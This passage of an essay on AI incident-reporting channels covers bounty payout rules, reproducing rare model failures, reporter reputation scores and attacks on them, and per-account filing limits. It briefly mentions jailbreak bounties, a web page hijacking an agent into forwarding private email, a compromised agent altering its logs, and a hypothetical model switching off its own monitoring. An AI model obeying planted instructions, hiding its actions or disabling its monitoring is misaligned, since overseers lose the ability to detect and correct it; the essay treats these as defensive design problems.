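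These terms can also exclude important reports. Suppose an ordinary user asks a chatbot about her insulin and gets one dangerous answer. She would earn nothing under either set of rules, because she hasn't found a universal jailbreak, there is no attacker, and she probably can't reproduce the failure. Yet her report may matter more than most reports that earn a bounty. She may not want money, but she needs a way to report the answer without meeting a bounty's conditions.

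### Choosing what to reward

An operator can change several parts of the farmer's sum, and every change costs some genuine reporters their reward.

| Payout design | What it does to the farmer | Whom it disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only for systematic failures | Makes a report that can pass expensive to produce | Beginners, and anyone who saw one grave failure |
| Pay once per cause | Makes variants worthless after the first | Someone who independently found the same flaw |
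| Small awards with a cap per person | Limits the total gain | Prolific honest testers |
| Invitation only | Shuts out unknown senders | Skilled people nobody has heard of |
| Thanks without money | Removes the cash prize | People who test for a living |

Paying only for systematic failures has the best support from AI programmes, since the DEF CON reviewers eventually adopted this rule for jailbreaks and Anthropic starts with it. The operator should state a numerical threshold in advance, for example that a technique must work on at least half of 40 questions the operator chooses. Without a number, reviewers end up arguing with each reporter over what "systematic" means.

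Paying once per cause is the most direct way to deter mass-produced reports, but reviewers have to decide when two jailbreaks share a cause. One practical test is whether the same fix stops both. If a filter trained on the first jailbreak also blocks the second, the second was probably a variant. A drawback is that reporters may have to wait for the fix to learn whether they will be paid, which is hard on those who need the money.

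Paying for reports can also encourage people to rush them. Bugcrowd found people using automation to claim common types of flaw as soon as a programme opened, before they had shown any impact, and banned the practice. To avoid rewarding haste, an operator should pay the first report that contains enough evidence, even if a vaguer one about the same flaw arrived earlier.

Small awards are the best way to keep a promising beginner reporting, as long as each person can collect only a few. With a limit of three awards of $50, the security engineer would have received $150 before he had to aim for larger awards, and a farmer with a thousand working variants would receive no more. To enforce the limit, the operator has to check that nobody is collecting under several names. It can do this when it pays, so people who only want to report a danger never have to identify themselves. A limit on the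 total budget is riskier because farmers can use it up, leaving genuine finders with nothing until the operator adds more money.

Inviting specific people to report cuts the reviewers' workload most predictably, and an operator can choose people whose earlier work it knows. Invitations suit tests of an unreleased filter, where the operator also wants to keep details private. But if a company had invited only jailbreak specialists to DEF CON, it might well have missed the participant who noticed the problem with legal advice. An invited group therefore needs some members from outside security, and people who weren't invited need another way to submit reports.

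Ending payments is simple and reversible. curl's experience shows that a well-known project can still receive plenty of good reports without paying, when AI tools make them easy to produce. A less famous system may attract few volunteers, and credit is worth little to a reporter who has to stay anonymous. Charging people to file would raise *c* instead, but Stenberg rejected a fee as hostile to an open project and likely to keep out some people with real findings.

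For most AI developers, combining an unpaid reporting channel with a separate bounty looks better than using either alone. The unpaid channel should let anyone report a danger without having to prove that it is systematic. The bounty can offer large rewards for systematic failures, paid once per cause, with two or three small awards for newcomers whose single examples are new to the reviewers. The operator can still choose to reward an unpaid report that turns out to be important. If the operator never advertises an amount for these later rewards, bounty farmers have little basis for estimating what they could earn.

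## Requiring that a reported failure be reproduced

An operator that lets anyone report a danger still has to check whether the danger is real. The usual test is to reproduce the failure, either by rerunning it or by finding it in the operator's own logs. This works well for ordinary software. For example, the fake HTTP/3 report to curl lost credibility because nobody could follow its steps. A language model is harder to test because it can give one customer a dangerous answer and the next a safe one, even if both word their question identically.

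### Rerunning a failure

Suppose a customer reports that the pharmacy's chatbot recommended twice the safe dose of a painkiller. The pharmacy's staff can test the claim in eight steps:

1. Copy the conversation and everything attached to it before the usual deletion date.
2. Load the exact version of the model that the customer used, with the filter and system prompt of that day.
3. Restore the settings, above all the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and the seed, the number from which the random choices start.
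4. Restore the whole conversation, the custom instructions and the memory as they stood at the time.
5. Restore the tools, including any web page or database the chatbot read and the permissions it had.
6. Write down what will count as a failure and how many runs to make.
7. Run the conversation that many times and judge every answer by the written rule.
8. Record the number of failures and the number of runs, along with anything nobody could restore.

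Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers routinely keep most of this information. They want records of a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. They also want a record of what changed in each new version, so that investigators can see whether a recent update introduced the problem.

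Users rarely know which version of a system they used, and Longpre and colleagues note that a failure may stop being reproducible once the developer has fixed it. Staff should therefore test the old version to check whether the report was true, and the current one to see whether anything still needs fixing.

The rule in step 6 has to be set before the runs because many answers are borderline, and a reviewer who sets it after seeing the results can choose one that gives the verdict the company prefers. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, and had another model label every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. One request drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. Its failure rate is 40% if only full answers count as failures, and 85% if partial ones count too.

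Judges can still disagree when they apply the same written rule. Larsen gave two models the same instructions for judging, and they agreed on 89% of the labels.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Across Larsen's 20 runs, 18% to 28% of requests got different labels, depending on the model. Even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the likeliest next word, the label changed for 5% to 12% of requests, partly because the judge did not always label answers consistently. At a temperature of 1, the label changed for 13% to 24%. These models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, and large commercial systems may be more consistent.

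Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical text on a commercial-sized model either. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), the AI company Thinking Machines sent the same request to a model with 235 billion parameters 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. Willison (2025) relays the company's explanation that the number of requests a server processes together varies with its load, which slightly alters the arithmetic. Code that always calculates in the same way made all 1,000 answers identical but reduced performance. If an operator adopts this code only after someone reports a failure, its reruns will be consistent, but they may all give the safe answer.

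Staff should normally rerun a reported prompt at the temperature customers get. If they lower it to zero to make the results more consistent, they may see the same safe answer 20 times and never see the rare unsafe one.

Failures in agents are harder still to reproduce, because a rerun has to recreate the model's environment too. The page that hijacked the woman's agent and made it forward a private email may have changed within the hour. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report about a compromised agent needs to contain. They warn that manipulated text may exist only briefly, and recommend storing everything the agent read so that any later change can be detected. A failure can also arise from how components interact, even if each one works properly when tested alone.

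The rerun must not send another private email to a stranger, so engineers need a dummy mailbox and a copy of the page. If the agent then behaves well, they can't tell whether the report was false or the copy was missing something.

### The failures that reruns miss

If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

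1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| How often the failure occurs | Chance of seeing it in 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | nearly 100% | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 88% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 29,956 |

A rule that a reported failure must recur within 20 runs would reject 98% of true reports about a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs. Yet if a million customers asked the question that triggers it, about 1,000 would get the dangerous answer. A high-weight channel exists largely to catch failures like this, which ordinary tests miss.

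Twenty safe answers are also very weak evidence about the reporter's honesty. All 20 runs will be safe if the report is fabricated, but they will also all be safe 98% of the time if it truthfully describes a 1-in-1,000 failure. The runs do establish, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 14%.

In practice each question has its own failure rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found many with a rate that was below 1% but not zero, including attempted jailbreaks that the model refused almost every time. When the rates differ, the chance that at least one of *n* questions goes wrong is

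1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

If a model fails one time in 1,000 on each of 1,000 different questions, asking every question once will probably produce at least one failure, even though rerunning any one of them 20 times would probably produce none.

Running a short question 2,995 times costs perhaps $30 if each answer costs a cent. Reading the answers is more expensive, because one person would need 25 hours at 30 seconds each. Software can screen them instead, but if it wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as dangerous, there will be about 30 false alarms alongside the three or so real failures. Someone has to read all the marked answers before the report counts as reproduced.

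An operator with full access to the model can check a reported failure in a single pass instead of thousands of runs. Before choosing each word, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and Jones and colleagues used these probabilities to measure how likely a model was to write the key word of a dangerous answer. The pharmacy's developer could give the model the conversation and the start of the reported reply, then read off the probability of "two tablets" where the safe answer is "one". This probability applies only to replies that have already begun that way, so the true failure rate may be much lower. It also doesn't account for any filter that would have caught the answer.

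Jones and colleagues also used the riskiest questions in a 900-question test to forecast the risk among 90,000 questions, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. These forecasts are too rough to settle whether a particular report is true, but they could help an operator decide whether a rare failure will matter once millions of people use the system.

### Three standards of proof

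An operator doesn't need the same proof for every decision.

| Standard | What staff have to establish | Best use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One logged occurrence | The answer is in the log, and nothing earlier in the conversation explains it away | Raising an alarm | Investigators spend time on some flukes |
| A measured rate | The number of failures in a fixed number of runs | Making a repair | A rare failure needs thousands of runs |
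| A general pattern | The failure appears across many prompts that the operator chose | Paying a reward | It excludes a single grave failure |

One logged occurrence should be enough to raise an alarm, which means assigning an engineer to the problem at once. If the log shows that a pharmacy's chatbot recommended a dangerous dose to someone who asked an ordinary question, the pharmacy gains nothing by waiting for it to happen to a second customer. The alarm can justify a narrow temporary filter while staff measure how often the failure occurs.

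Staff need to measure how often a failure occurs before they repair it, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the repair worked. If the failure occurred in 1% of runs before the repair, 299 runs without a failure afterwards are good evidence that the rate has fallen. If it occurred in 0.1% of runs, they need 2,995. An engineer who finds a plain programming error can fix it without measuring the rate, but few failures of language models have such a simple cause.

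A failure rate can also help show what needs repair. McGregor and colleagues discuss two cases in which lawyers filed court briefs containing case law that a language model had invented. They ask whether this was the expected result of a known error rate or a sign of a deeper problem. One brief isn't enough to tell. If the rate is much higher than the documentation suggests, the developer has to correct the documentation or the model.

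Payment should usually depend on showing a general pattern of failure. A reporter can search through thousands of prompts for one peculiar wording that triggers a failure nine times in ten, and that high rate is weak evidence of what other users will see. A minimum success rate is still a fair condition for some failures. A single malicious page can be enough for a hijacked agent to do harm, and OpenAI's bounty requires the hijack to work at least half the time. The reporter's chance of meeting such a threshold depends on the number of runs. An attack that works 60% of the time would miss a 50% threshold in about 17% of ten-run tests, but in fewer than 2% of 100-run tests. The operator should therefore publish the number of runs along with the threshold.

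### Confirmation from the operator's logs

Staff can avoid most of the difficulty with rare failures by looking up the original conversation, since they only need to find the one time the failure happened. This also exposes fabricated reports and spares reporters from repeating a frightening exchange. Ezell and colleagues note that users reporting a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the right records. Few people would know where to find this ID, and several developers asked Longpre and colleagues for a way to generate a link to the session automatically. A report button inside the chat could attach the ID and preserve the log in one click.

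A report can match the log and still be staged, so someone has to read the whole conversation. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest also recording every read and write to an agent's memory, which would let a reviewer trace an instruction planted weeks earlier to the conversation it came from. Agent logs can also be hard to interpret. A log may show where on a page the agent clicked, but not that the button there was marked "approve".

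Sometimes there is no log to check. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its rules. If a customer spends six weeks in hospital before reporting the painkiller advice, the evidence could be gone. Some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements under which the company normally stores nothing. The EU's AI Act will require operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, from December 2027 at the earliest. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that even six months may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent gradually. The Act also doesn't specify that the logs must cover tool calls or changes to memory.

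When a pharmacy's chatbot runs on another company's model, the records may be split between the two companies. The pharmacy knows which customer was chatting, but the model's developer may have only the text that passed through its servers. Someone has to match the two sets of records, and both companies may be unwilling to share theirs.

When a model runs on the reporter's own computer, the developer has no log of what happened, and the reporter could have altered the model before using it. But anyone can download the same version and try the same prompt. The form should ask for the settings and for a digital fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The original developer isn't responsible for fixing a failure that appears only in an edited copy.

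Logs also contain private information. An operator should check that the reporter owns the account before opening a conversation, or a malicious report could lead staff to read a stranger's messages. Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports contain redacted logs, with fuller versions available to investigators on request. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest that someone might attack a company just to force it to disclose confidential information in the resulting incident report. The operator therefore has to decide separately what to store and what to disclose.

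The accused company still holds the evidence, and Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. The company could deposit a fingerprint of each day's logs with an outside body, which would reveal later changes to the logs but not events the company never recorded. For serious cases, Ezell and colleagues recommend giving investigators secure access to the system itself, on the company's premises if necessary. The logs also need to be stored where the agent cannot change them, because a compromised agent might alter them to hide what it did.

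### Who does the work

A strict rule can shift nearly all the work to the reporter. At two minutes a run, 20 runs would take the customer 40 minutes, and 2,995 would take about 100 hours. She also can't load an old version, read the system prompt or fix the seed. A professional tester can automate the runs, so it's reasonable to ask for a measured failure rate before paying them a bounty. An ordinary user should only have to describe what happened, identify the conversation and give permission to look it up.

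The operator then has to pay for the staff, the storage and the reruns. It can limit the cost by checking the log first, rerunning the prompt about 20 times if the log is missing, and doing thousands of runs only for claims of serious harm. Judging medical or legal answers takes someone who knows the subject. McGregor and colleagues advise an organisation that can't judge reports about a particular use of its model to consider forbidding that use.

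An incident database has no logs, so it must rely on the developer or an outside laboratory to reproduce a reported failure. The public trusts a laboratory's result more than the developer's, but someone has to fund the work, and the laboratory can usually test only AI systems that are still on sale.

Longpre and Appel want reporters, even anonymous ones, to be able to stay in touch with the developer while it tries to reproduce the failure. This takes some staff time but can save a report that would otherwise fail. For example, asking about custom instructions might reveal the setting that the rerun left out. Demands for proof drive some honest reporters away, so the operator should ask only for what its next decision requires.

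### Keeping unreproduced reports open

Many channels can only accept or reject a checked report. An operator needs a third outcome, "not reproduced", for reports that it has tested without seeing the failure. Staff keep these reports on file, with the version tested and the number of runs without the failure, and look at them again if a similar report arrives. If the complete log contradicts a report, the operator can close it instead. If the version in the report no longer exists, staff should record that nobody could run the test.

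The advantage is that the results of weak tests can be combined. Suppose ten customers report the same double dose over several months, and staff make 300 runs for each report. If the failure occurs one time in 1,000, each set of runs has only a 26% chance of finding it. All 3,000 runs together have a 95% chance, provided the model hasn't changed. If staff had rejected the first report outright, they might have started over with each later one.

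Matching reports has to allow for different wording, since one customer may write "double dose" and another "two tablets instead of one". Security researchers advised Longpre and colleagues to look for duplicate reports by comparing their meaning instead of their exact text. Software can suggest matches for a person to confirm.

Attackers can add 10,000 false reports to the file without taking up much storage or anyone's time, but the reports become a problem if the operator acts on the number of matches. An attacker could file 20 similar reports in the spring so that a forged one looks well supported in the autumn. Matches should therefore only prompt another test, because extra reports don't make a falsely reported failure any more likely to occur in a rerun or appear in the log.

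The cost of retesting depends on how many different claims the 10,000 reports make. At 300 runs per claim and a cent per run, testing 20 claims costs about $60, but testing a new claim from every report costs $30,000. Testing an agent would cost far more. An attacker with a language model can easily invent that many claims, so the operator needs a fixed budget for retesting. It should spend the budget first on claims of grave harm that have some support in the logs, and set aside a small part for reports drawn at random, because a true report may have no log.

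Old reports also need an expiry rule. A minor claim can lapse if no matching report arrives within a year. For a serious claim, the operator can delete the personal details but keep a short description, the system version and the test results. These are enough to recognise the failure if someone reports it again.

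## Weighting reports by the reporter's record

An operator that can't test every report thoroughly has to decide which to test first. People who have been right before are more likely to be right again, so bug bounty platforms give each reporter a reputation score based on how their earlier reports turned out.

### From a record to a probability

Bayes' rule gives how much a reporter's record should change the probability that a report is genuine. If 5% of reports are genuine, the odds that a given report is genuine are 1 to 19. Suppose people with at least three confirmed reports file 30% of genuine reports but only 3% of false ones. A genuine report is then ten times as likely as a false one to come from such a person, so the odds that a report from one of them is genuine are 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%.

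Among 1,000 reports, reporters trusted for their record would file 15 of the 50 genuine ones and about 29 of the 950 false ones. An operator that read only their reports would miss the other 35 genuine ones.

The reporter's record can be combined with a check. In the earlier example, a report that passed the check had a 32% chance of being genuine. If the reporter also has the good record, the chance is about 83%, assuming the check is as accurate for trusted reporters as for everyone else.

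To score one person, the operator can treat every newcomer as if they had already filed *m* reports, of which the usual share *p* were genuine. After *r* confirmed and *s* rejected reports, the estimated chance that the next one is genuine is

(*mp* + *r*) / (*m* + *r* + *s*)

| Record | Estimate if *m* = 20 | Estimate if *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 5% | 5% |
| 1 confirmed | 10% | 37% |
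| 9 confirmed, 1 rejected | 33% | 76% |
| 50 confirmed | 73% | 96% |
| 10 rejected | 3% | 0.8% |

The operator can choose *m* from its own history. If people whose first report was confirmed were right about 37% of the time on their second report, *m* should be about 2. If they were right only 10% of the time, *m* should be about 20.

The starting share *p* also has to come from the operator's own channel, because it varies a lot. HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*, a post last edited in 2015, put the share of valid reports at 19% on average for the programmes HackerOne hosted, but as low as 6% for some. The security company Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 submissions to its public bounty, also about 19%.

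A reporter's score should not change when staff test the report and don't see the failure. Otherwise, someone who truthfully reports a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs will usually get a lower score for it.

### Scores that bounty platforms use

According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a new profile starts with 100 points. A valid report adds 7, one closed as "informative" changes nothing, one closed as "not applicable" subtracts 5, and spam subtracts 10. Large bounties add up to 50 more. This total grows with volume, so HackerOne also calculates Signal, the average number of points per report, which ranges from −10 to 7. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* compares two imaginary reporters, Alice and Bob, who both have 141 points. Alice's Signal is 4.6 and Bob's is 2.09, because she was right more often.

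A programme can require a minimum Signal. HackerOne's *Signal Requirements* describes 0.0 as the long-standing default and 1.0 as a good starting point for new programmes. If every rejected report loses the reporter 5 points, a Signal of 0.0 means about 42% of the reports that count were valid, and 1.0 means half were. Each person below the threshold gets three trial reports in total for all the programmes they don't qualify for. One valid report restores all three, and someone who uses them up without success waits 90 days.

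HackerOne calculates Signal only for people with more than three closed reports, but doesn't otherwise adjust for a short record. Someone with four valid reports out of four gets the maximum of 7, the same as someone with 400 out of 400. With *m* = 20 and a 5% starting share, the formula above would give the first person 21% and the second 95%. The threshold also uses only the past year's activity, so someone who sends one excellent report a year may never qualify.

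Bugcrowd calculates a reporter's accuracy score by dividing valid submissions by the total of valid and invalid ones, but it bases rank on total points. Its *Researcher Incentive Programs* describes tiers based on how many valid reports of the highest priority a person has ever sent, a count that never falls, however many worthless reports the same person files. O'Hare and Shepherd suggest in *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) that using reputation points to decide who can join private programmes may encourage people to submit more reports of lower quality.

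In 2026 Bugcrowd also began letting people with a consistently excellent record skip ahead in its queue of reports. Its staff had previously sorted reports by severity, which put a first-time submitter in the same queue as someone with hundreds of verified findings.

A threshold can shut newcomers out of a reporting platform. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, received over 30 reports in the month to 15 January 2026, more than its security team could handle. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) announced a minimum Signal of 1.0 but still welcomed new researchers. On 19 February the project added that people without any Signal could no longer submit through HackerOne and would have to contact a security steward through Slack, a workplace chat service.

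### Learning who is reliable

Most flags never get a verdict, so an operator may want to estimate how reliable people are and which flags are right at the same time. Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues (2017), in *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals*, proposed an algorithm called Detective that does this for news stories on a social network. Each day, it chooses a few stories for an expert to check:

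1. For each user, it counts how often they flagged or passed over stories that the expert later judged fake or real.
2. From these counts, it works out a range of plausible values for two rates: how often the user flags fake stories and how often they leave real ones alone. It draws one value at random for each.
3. It uses these rates and Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that each story is fake, taking account of everyone who saw the story, including those who did not flag it.
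4. It multiplies that chance by the number of people who would still see the story, and sends the stories with the highest results to the expert.
5. The network removes the stories that the expert judges fake, and the expert's verdicts update the counts.

Suppose 20% of stories are fake. A flag from a user who is right 90% of the time raises the chance that a story is fake to about 69%. A flag from a user who is wrong 90% of the time lowers it to about 3%. A flag from a user who guesses at random leaves it at 20%.

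The random draw in step 2 helps the algorithm learn about newcomers. Tschiatschek and colleagues consider one user whom the operator knows to be slightly better than chance and another who is either always right or always wrong. An algorithm that uses only its best estimate of each user can keep following the first and never learn whether the second is right or wrong. The random draw sometimes leads the algorithm to trust the second user, and the expert's verdict then settles the question. An operator that checks only reports from people it already trusts will make the same mistake as the algorithm without the draw.

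Tschiatschek and colleagues tested Detective only in simulation, using real friendships among 4,039 Facebook users but invented stories and flags. Detective still worked when most users were spammers, while a version that trusted everyone equally got worse as the number of spammers grew. But the simulated spammers were wrong 90% of the time in every round, which makes them easy to identify, whereas a real attacker could flag honestly for months before lying once.

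The algorithm also assumes that users decide independently. In the example above, flags from three users who are each right 90% of the time would raise the chance to 99.5%. If one person controls all three accounts, the three flags provide no more evidence than one, and the right figure is still 69%.

An AI company would have to adapt the method, because usually only one person sees a given answer, so there are no other users who saw it and chose not to flag it. The company could instead apply the method to groups of reports about the same alleged failure. Reliable reporters may also be rarer than the method requires. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite a study of LinkedIn data in which only a few users were good at spotting fake accounts and remained so over time.

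### What 9,942 reports to HackerOne show

A reporter's reputation could also influence the people who check reports. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this, covers 9,942 publicly disclosed HackerOne reports from 316 programmes. Reviewers had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400.

The researchers first tested whether software could make the same decisions. On 1,989 of the reports, OpenAI's GPT-5 recognised 91% of the valid ones but only about 28% of the invalid ones. Its accuracy was 82%, lower than the 86% it would have scored by accepting every report. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, caught 44% of the invalid reports. RoBERTa, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on the other reports, caught about 43% and did best overall.

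GPT-5 was much better at assessing reports when it was given similar past reports and reviewers' reasons for rejecting the invalid ones. For reports about leaked information, the share of invalid ones it identified rose from 29% to 86%. Giving it details of which websites and products each programme covered helped little and lowered its overall accuracy. Newer models may do better without such help, but operators can easily keep a collection of past decisions and the reasons for them.

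Zheng and colleagues then looked for favouritism. They found 259 pairs of very similar reports that had received different verdicts. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better verdict in 60% of the pairs and the worse verdict in 25%. In the rest, the two reporters had equal reputations.

They also split reporters at the median reputation and compared RoBERTa's judgements with the reviewers'.

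| | High reputation | Low reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Reports accepted by reviewers that the model also accepted | 96.5% | 94.4% |
| Reports rejected by reviewers that the model accepted | 69.4% | 53.4% |
| Reports rejected by the model that reviewers had accepted | 59% | 31% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that reviewers are more lenient towards people with high reputations, citing a gap of 0.16 in the false positive rate (second row) and only 0.02 in the true positive rate (first row). But both rows measure the model's errors and treat the reviewers' verdicts as correct, so neither shows how lenient the reviewers were.

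The third row comes closer to showing favouritism, since reviewers accepted reports that the model had classified as invalid. However, the published rates imply that about 93% of the high-reputation group's reports were valid, compared with 79% of the low-reputation group's. If the low-reputation group had also had 93% valid reports and the model had made errors at the same rates, reviewers would have accepted about 60% of that group's reports that the model classified as invalid, instead of 31%. The whole gap could therefore exist without any favouritism.

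A correlational study like this cannot separate the effect of a reputation from the effect of whatever earned it. People with high reputations may find more real flaws and explain them better, including in screenshots and videos that the models could not read. A favourable verdict also raises the reporter's score, and Zheng and colleagues took scores from public profiles without saying that the scores predated the verdict. They also counted missing scores as zero. Their best example compares two reports of the same type of flaw, but the reports went to different companies, and the company that rejected its report said that no sensitive action was at risk. The disclosed reports are not typical of what reviewers see, because 86% of them were valid, far above the usual share.

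An operator could test whether reporters' scores influence verdicts in its own channel by hiding the scores from reviewers for a random half of reports. If trusted reporters do equally well in both halves, the score is not influencing verdicts. Until the operator has run this test, it is safer to hide the score from whoever decides whether a report is true, because a lenient verdict could raise a reporter's score and the higher score could lead to more leniency. Bugcrowd instead shows reviewers and programme owners a profile badge that indicates the quality of a person's earlier submissions.

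### How attackers get round a reputation

The simplest attack is to open many accounts, known as a Sybil attack. It gains little where a report's effect depends on the reporter's record, because each new account starts with a low score. It works much better where the operator counts accounts or gives each new one an allowance of reports. On HackerOne, for example, a hundred new accounts would have 300 trial reports between them.

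Accounts can also help each other if reporters judge one another's work. O'Hare and Shepherd propose paying outside testers to verify each report, which would save the operator time. But they note that a verifier might collude with the reporter, or get a genuine report dismissed so they can submit the flaw themselves. A record should therefore include only results that the operator or an independent laboratory has confirmed.

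A patient attacker builds a good record, then uses it to make one false report credible. With *m* = 20, a person with 50 confirmed reports has a score of 73%, and one rejection lowers it to 72%. On HackerOne's scale, 50 valid reports and one marked "not applicable" average about 6.8 out of 7. These penalties are too small to deter someone who could gain thousands of dollars from a single false report.

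AI systems make it easier to earn trust for a later false report, because people can produce genuine jailbreaks in bulk, as participants did at DEF CON. The operator can slow this down by counting reports with the same underlying cause only once, as with payments. It can also keep separate scores for different kinds of report, since being good at finding jailbreaks doesn't make someone a reliable witness to a medical error. But a score can't predict a trusted reporter's first lie, so a serious claim from the best reporter needs the same proof as one from a stranger.

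An attacker can save time by buying an account with a good record. A sudden change of language, device and payment details is a useful warning of a sale, although honest people also move abroad and replace their phones. An operator that suspects a sale can ask for proof of ownership or treat the account as new.

Finally, a person with a bad record can drop it by opening another account, which researchers call whitewashing. HackerOne's points make this attractive, because a score can fall to 0 while a new profile starts at 100. Durak, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Sandi*, list the known remedies: strong proof of identity, use of an existing system of digital certificates, extra steps to open an account, and worse treatment for new accounts. In Sandi itself, a design for scoring message senders, they leave the problem unsolved by assuming that nobody can open several accounts. But a damaged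 score can recover over time, so an honest person who made a mistake has less reason to start again.

### Why newcomers have to be distrusted

Whitewashing forces an operator to treat newcomers worse than it would like. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows why with a simple game. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 point each, two cheats get nothing, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see each name's past actions, and after each round some players leave and new ones arrive.

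If nobody can change names, the players can punish anyone who cheated in the last round, so cooperating is in each player's interest. But a cheat who can easily get a new name can take the 2 points, return as a stranger and be trusted again. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence, but then one accidental offence would end cooperation for everybody.

One arrangement that still works despite such mistakes is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers must cooperate with established players, who are often allowed to cheat them. Established players otherwise behave well, because they would lose more by starting again as newcomers than they would gain by cheating. Innocent newcomers are treated the same way because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable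 arrangement achieves significantly more cooperation.

If a share *α* of players leaves after each round, the dues cost the community

*α* / (2 − *α*)

of the value of full cooperation. With a tenth leaving each round, that is about 5%. Each player stays for ten rounds on average and loses roughly half of what one round of cooperation is worth, which is a tolerable price for someone who stays.

Distrusting newcomers until they build a record is much harder to justify in a safety channel, where many people will only ever send one report. The proof covers populations whose members stay for more than three rounds on average, so it gives no exact result for people who come once. But its reasoning suggests that they fare worst, since they would face the initial distrust and leave before getting anything in return. The number of newcomers is also growing, at least in software. Intigriti, a European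 bug bounty platform, reports that first-time submitters have spiked since September 2025, and that new researchers send almost twice as many reports in their first 30 days as they did a year earlier.

An entry fee would make the dues explicit, but Friedman and Resnick show that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats keeps poor people out. They prefer an identifier that each person can get only once. An intermediary checks who the person is and signs a new name without seeing it, much as signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper leaves a signature on the letter inside. The intermediary doesn't know which name the person has, but may guess if a new name appears in the channel immediately afterwards, so the person should wait before using it.

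This scheme would suit professional testers who want to build a record without revealing who they are. It would suit a frightened employee less well, because she would first have to prove her identity to a stranger. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players also distrust anyone who doesn't use a permanent name, because an honest player has no reason to refuse one. That reasoning doesn't hold for whistleblowers, whom Friedman and Resnick name among the people who benefit from anonymity.

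### One anonymous report about something grave

Suppose an engineer finds that her company's AI model has been switching off part of its own monitoring, and her managers tell her to forget it. She writes to an outside safety channel once, from a new address and without giving her name, so she has no record as a reporter and will never build one.

Under a rule like Node.js's, she could not use the main channel, and privately messaging a named person on Slack is a lot to ask of someone afraid of being identified. She does a little better with a score, but she still gets the newcomer's 5%, while a bounty hunter with nine confirmed reports out of ten gets 33%. If reviewers sort by score alone, the bounty hunter's report of a rude answer comes before hers.

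Multiplying the chance that a report is genuine by the harm it describes, then sorting by the result, corrects this. Detective similarly multiplies a story's chance of being fake by the number of people it would still reach. If her report describes 100 times as much harm as the bounty hunter's, it comes out about 15 times as urgent. Forgers claim grave harm too, so until someone has confirmed her report, the harm it describes should only get it reviewed sooner.

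The operator should be careful about treating a reporter's lack of a record as evidence against her. Victims and insiders usually report only once, so most genuine reports of grave harm may come from people without a record. If 90% of genuine grave reports and 90% of false ones come from such people, the missing record isn't evidence either way. Few operators will have received enough grave reports to estimate these shares, and until they have, they should assume the two are equal.

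All this favours letting a reporter's reputation affect when reviewers read a report, but never whether they read it. On a busy channel, though, the order can easily determine whether a report is read at all. If 50 reports arrive each day and reviewers have time for 40, always starting with the most trusted reporters, the ten left over will wait behind new reports from more trusted reporters the next day, and some will never be read.

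One remedy is to divide the work into two stages. In the first, someone who cannot see the scores spends two minutes on each of the 50 reports, or 100 minutes in total. This reader sends any serious claim that staff could check, for instance because it names a system and a date, straight to a full examination. In the second stage, reputation helps to order the remaining reports, but the operator reserves perhaps ten of the 40 daily places for reports drawn at random from people without a record. The operator also learns from those ten how often newcomers are right, which it could not learn by examining only trusted reporters. A flood of reports could still overwhelm the first stage, so this arrangement depends on some limit on filing.

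Scoring reporters by their record also weakens their privacy, because the operator has to link each person's reports to each other. Several reports from one account about the same team could be enough for the company to work out who the reporter is. The channel should accept reports without an account and give each sender a random case number, so that she can return to answer questions. These senders have no score, so reviewers judge their reports on what they contain.

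## Limiting how many reports one source can file

In a hypothetical channel, reviewers can read 24 reports a day. Every day, five people file one genuine report each, and an attacker files 100 false ones from ten accounts. If the reviewers choose at random from the 105 reports, they read about one genuine report a day on average, and none on about 27% of days. A limit of one report per account per day leaves the attacker with ten reports, so the reviewers can read all 15.

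If the attacker then opens another 90 accounts, the total goes back to 105 and the limit achieves nothing.

| Limit per account | Attacker's accounts | Reports per day | Genuine reports read, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 105 | 1.1 |
| 1 a day | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 1 a day | 19 | 24 | 5 |
| 1 a day | 100 | 105 | 1.1 |
| 1 a day | 1,000 | 1,005 | 0.1 |

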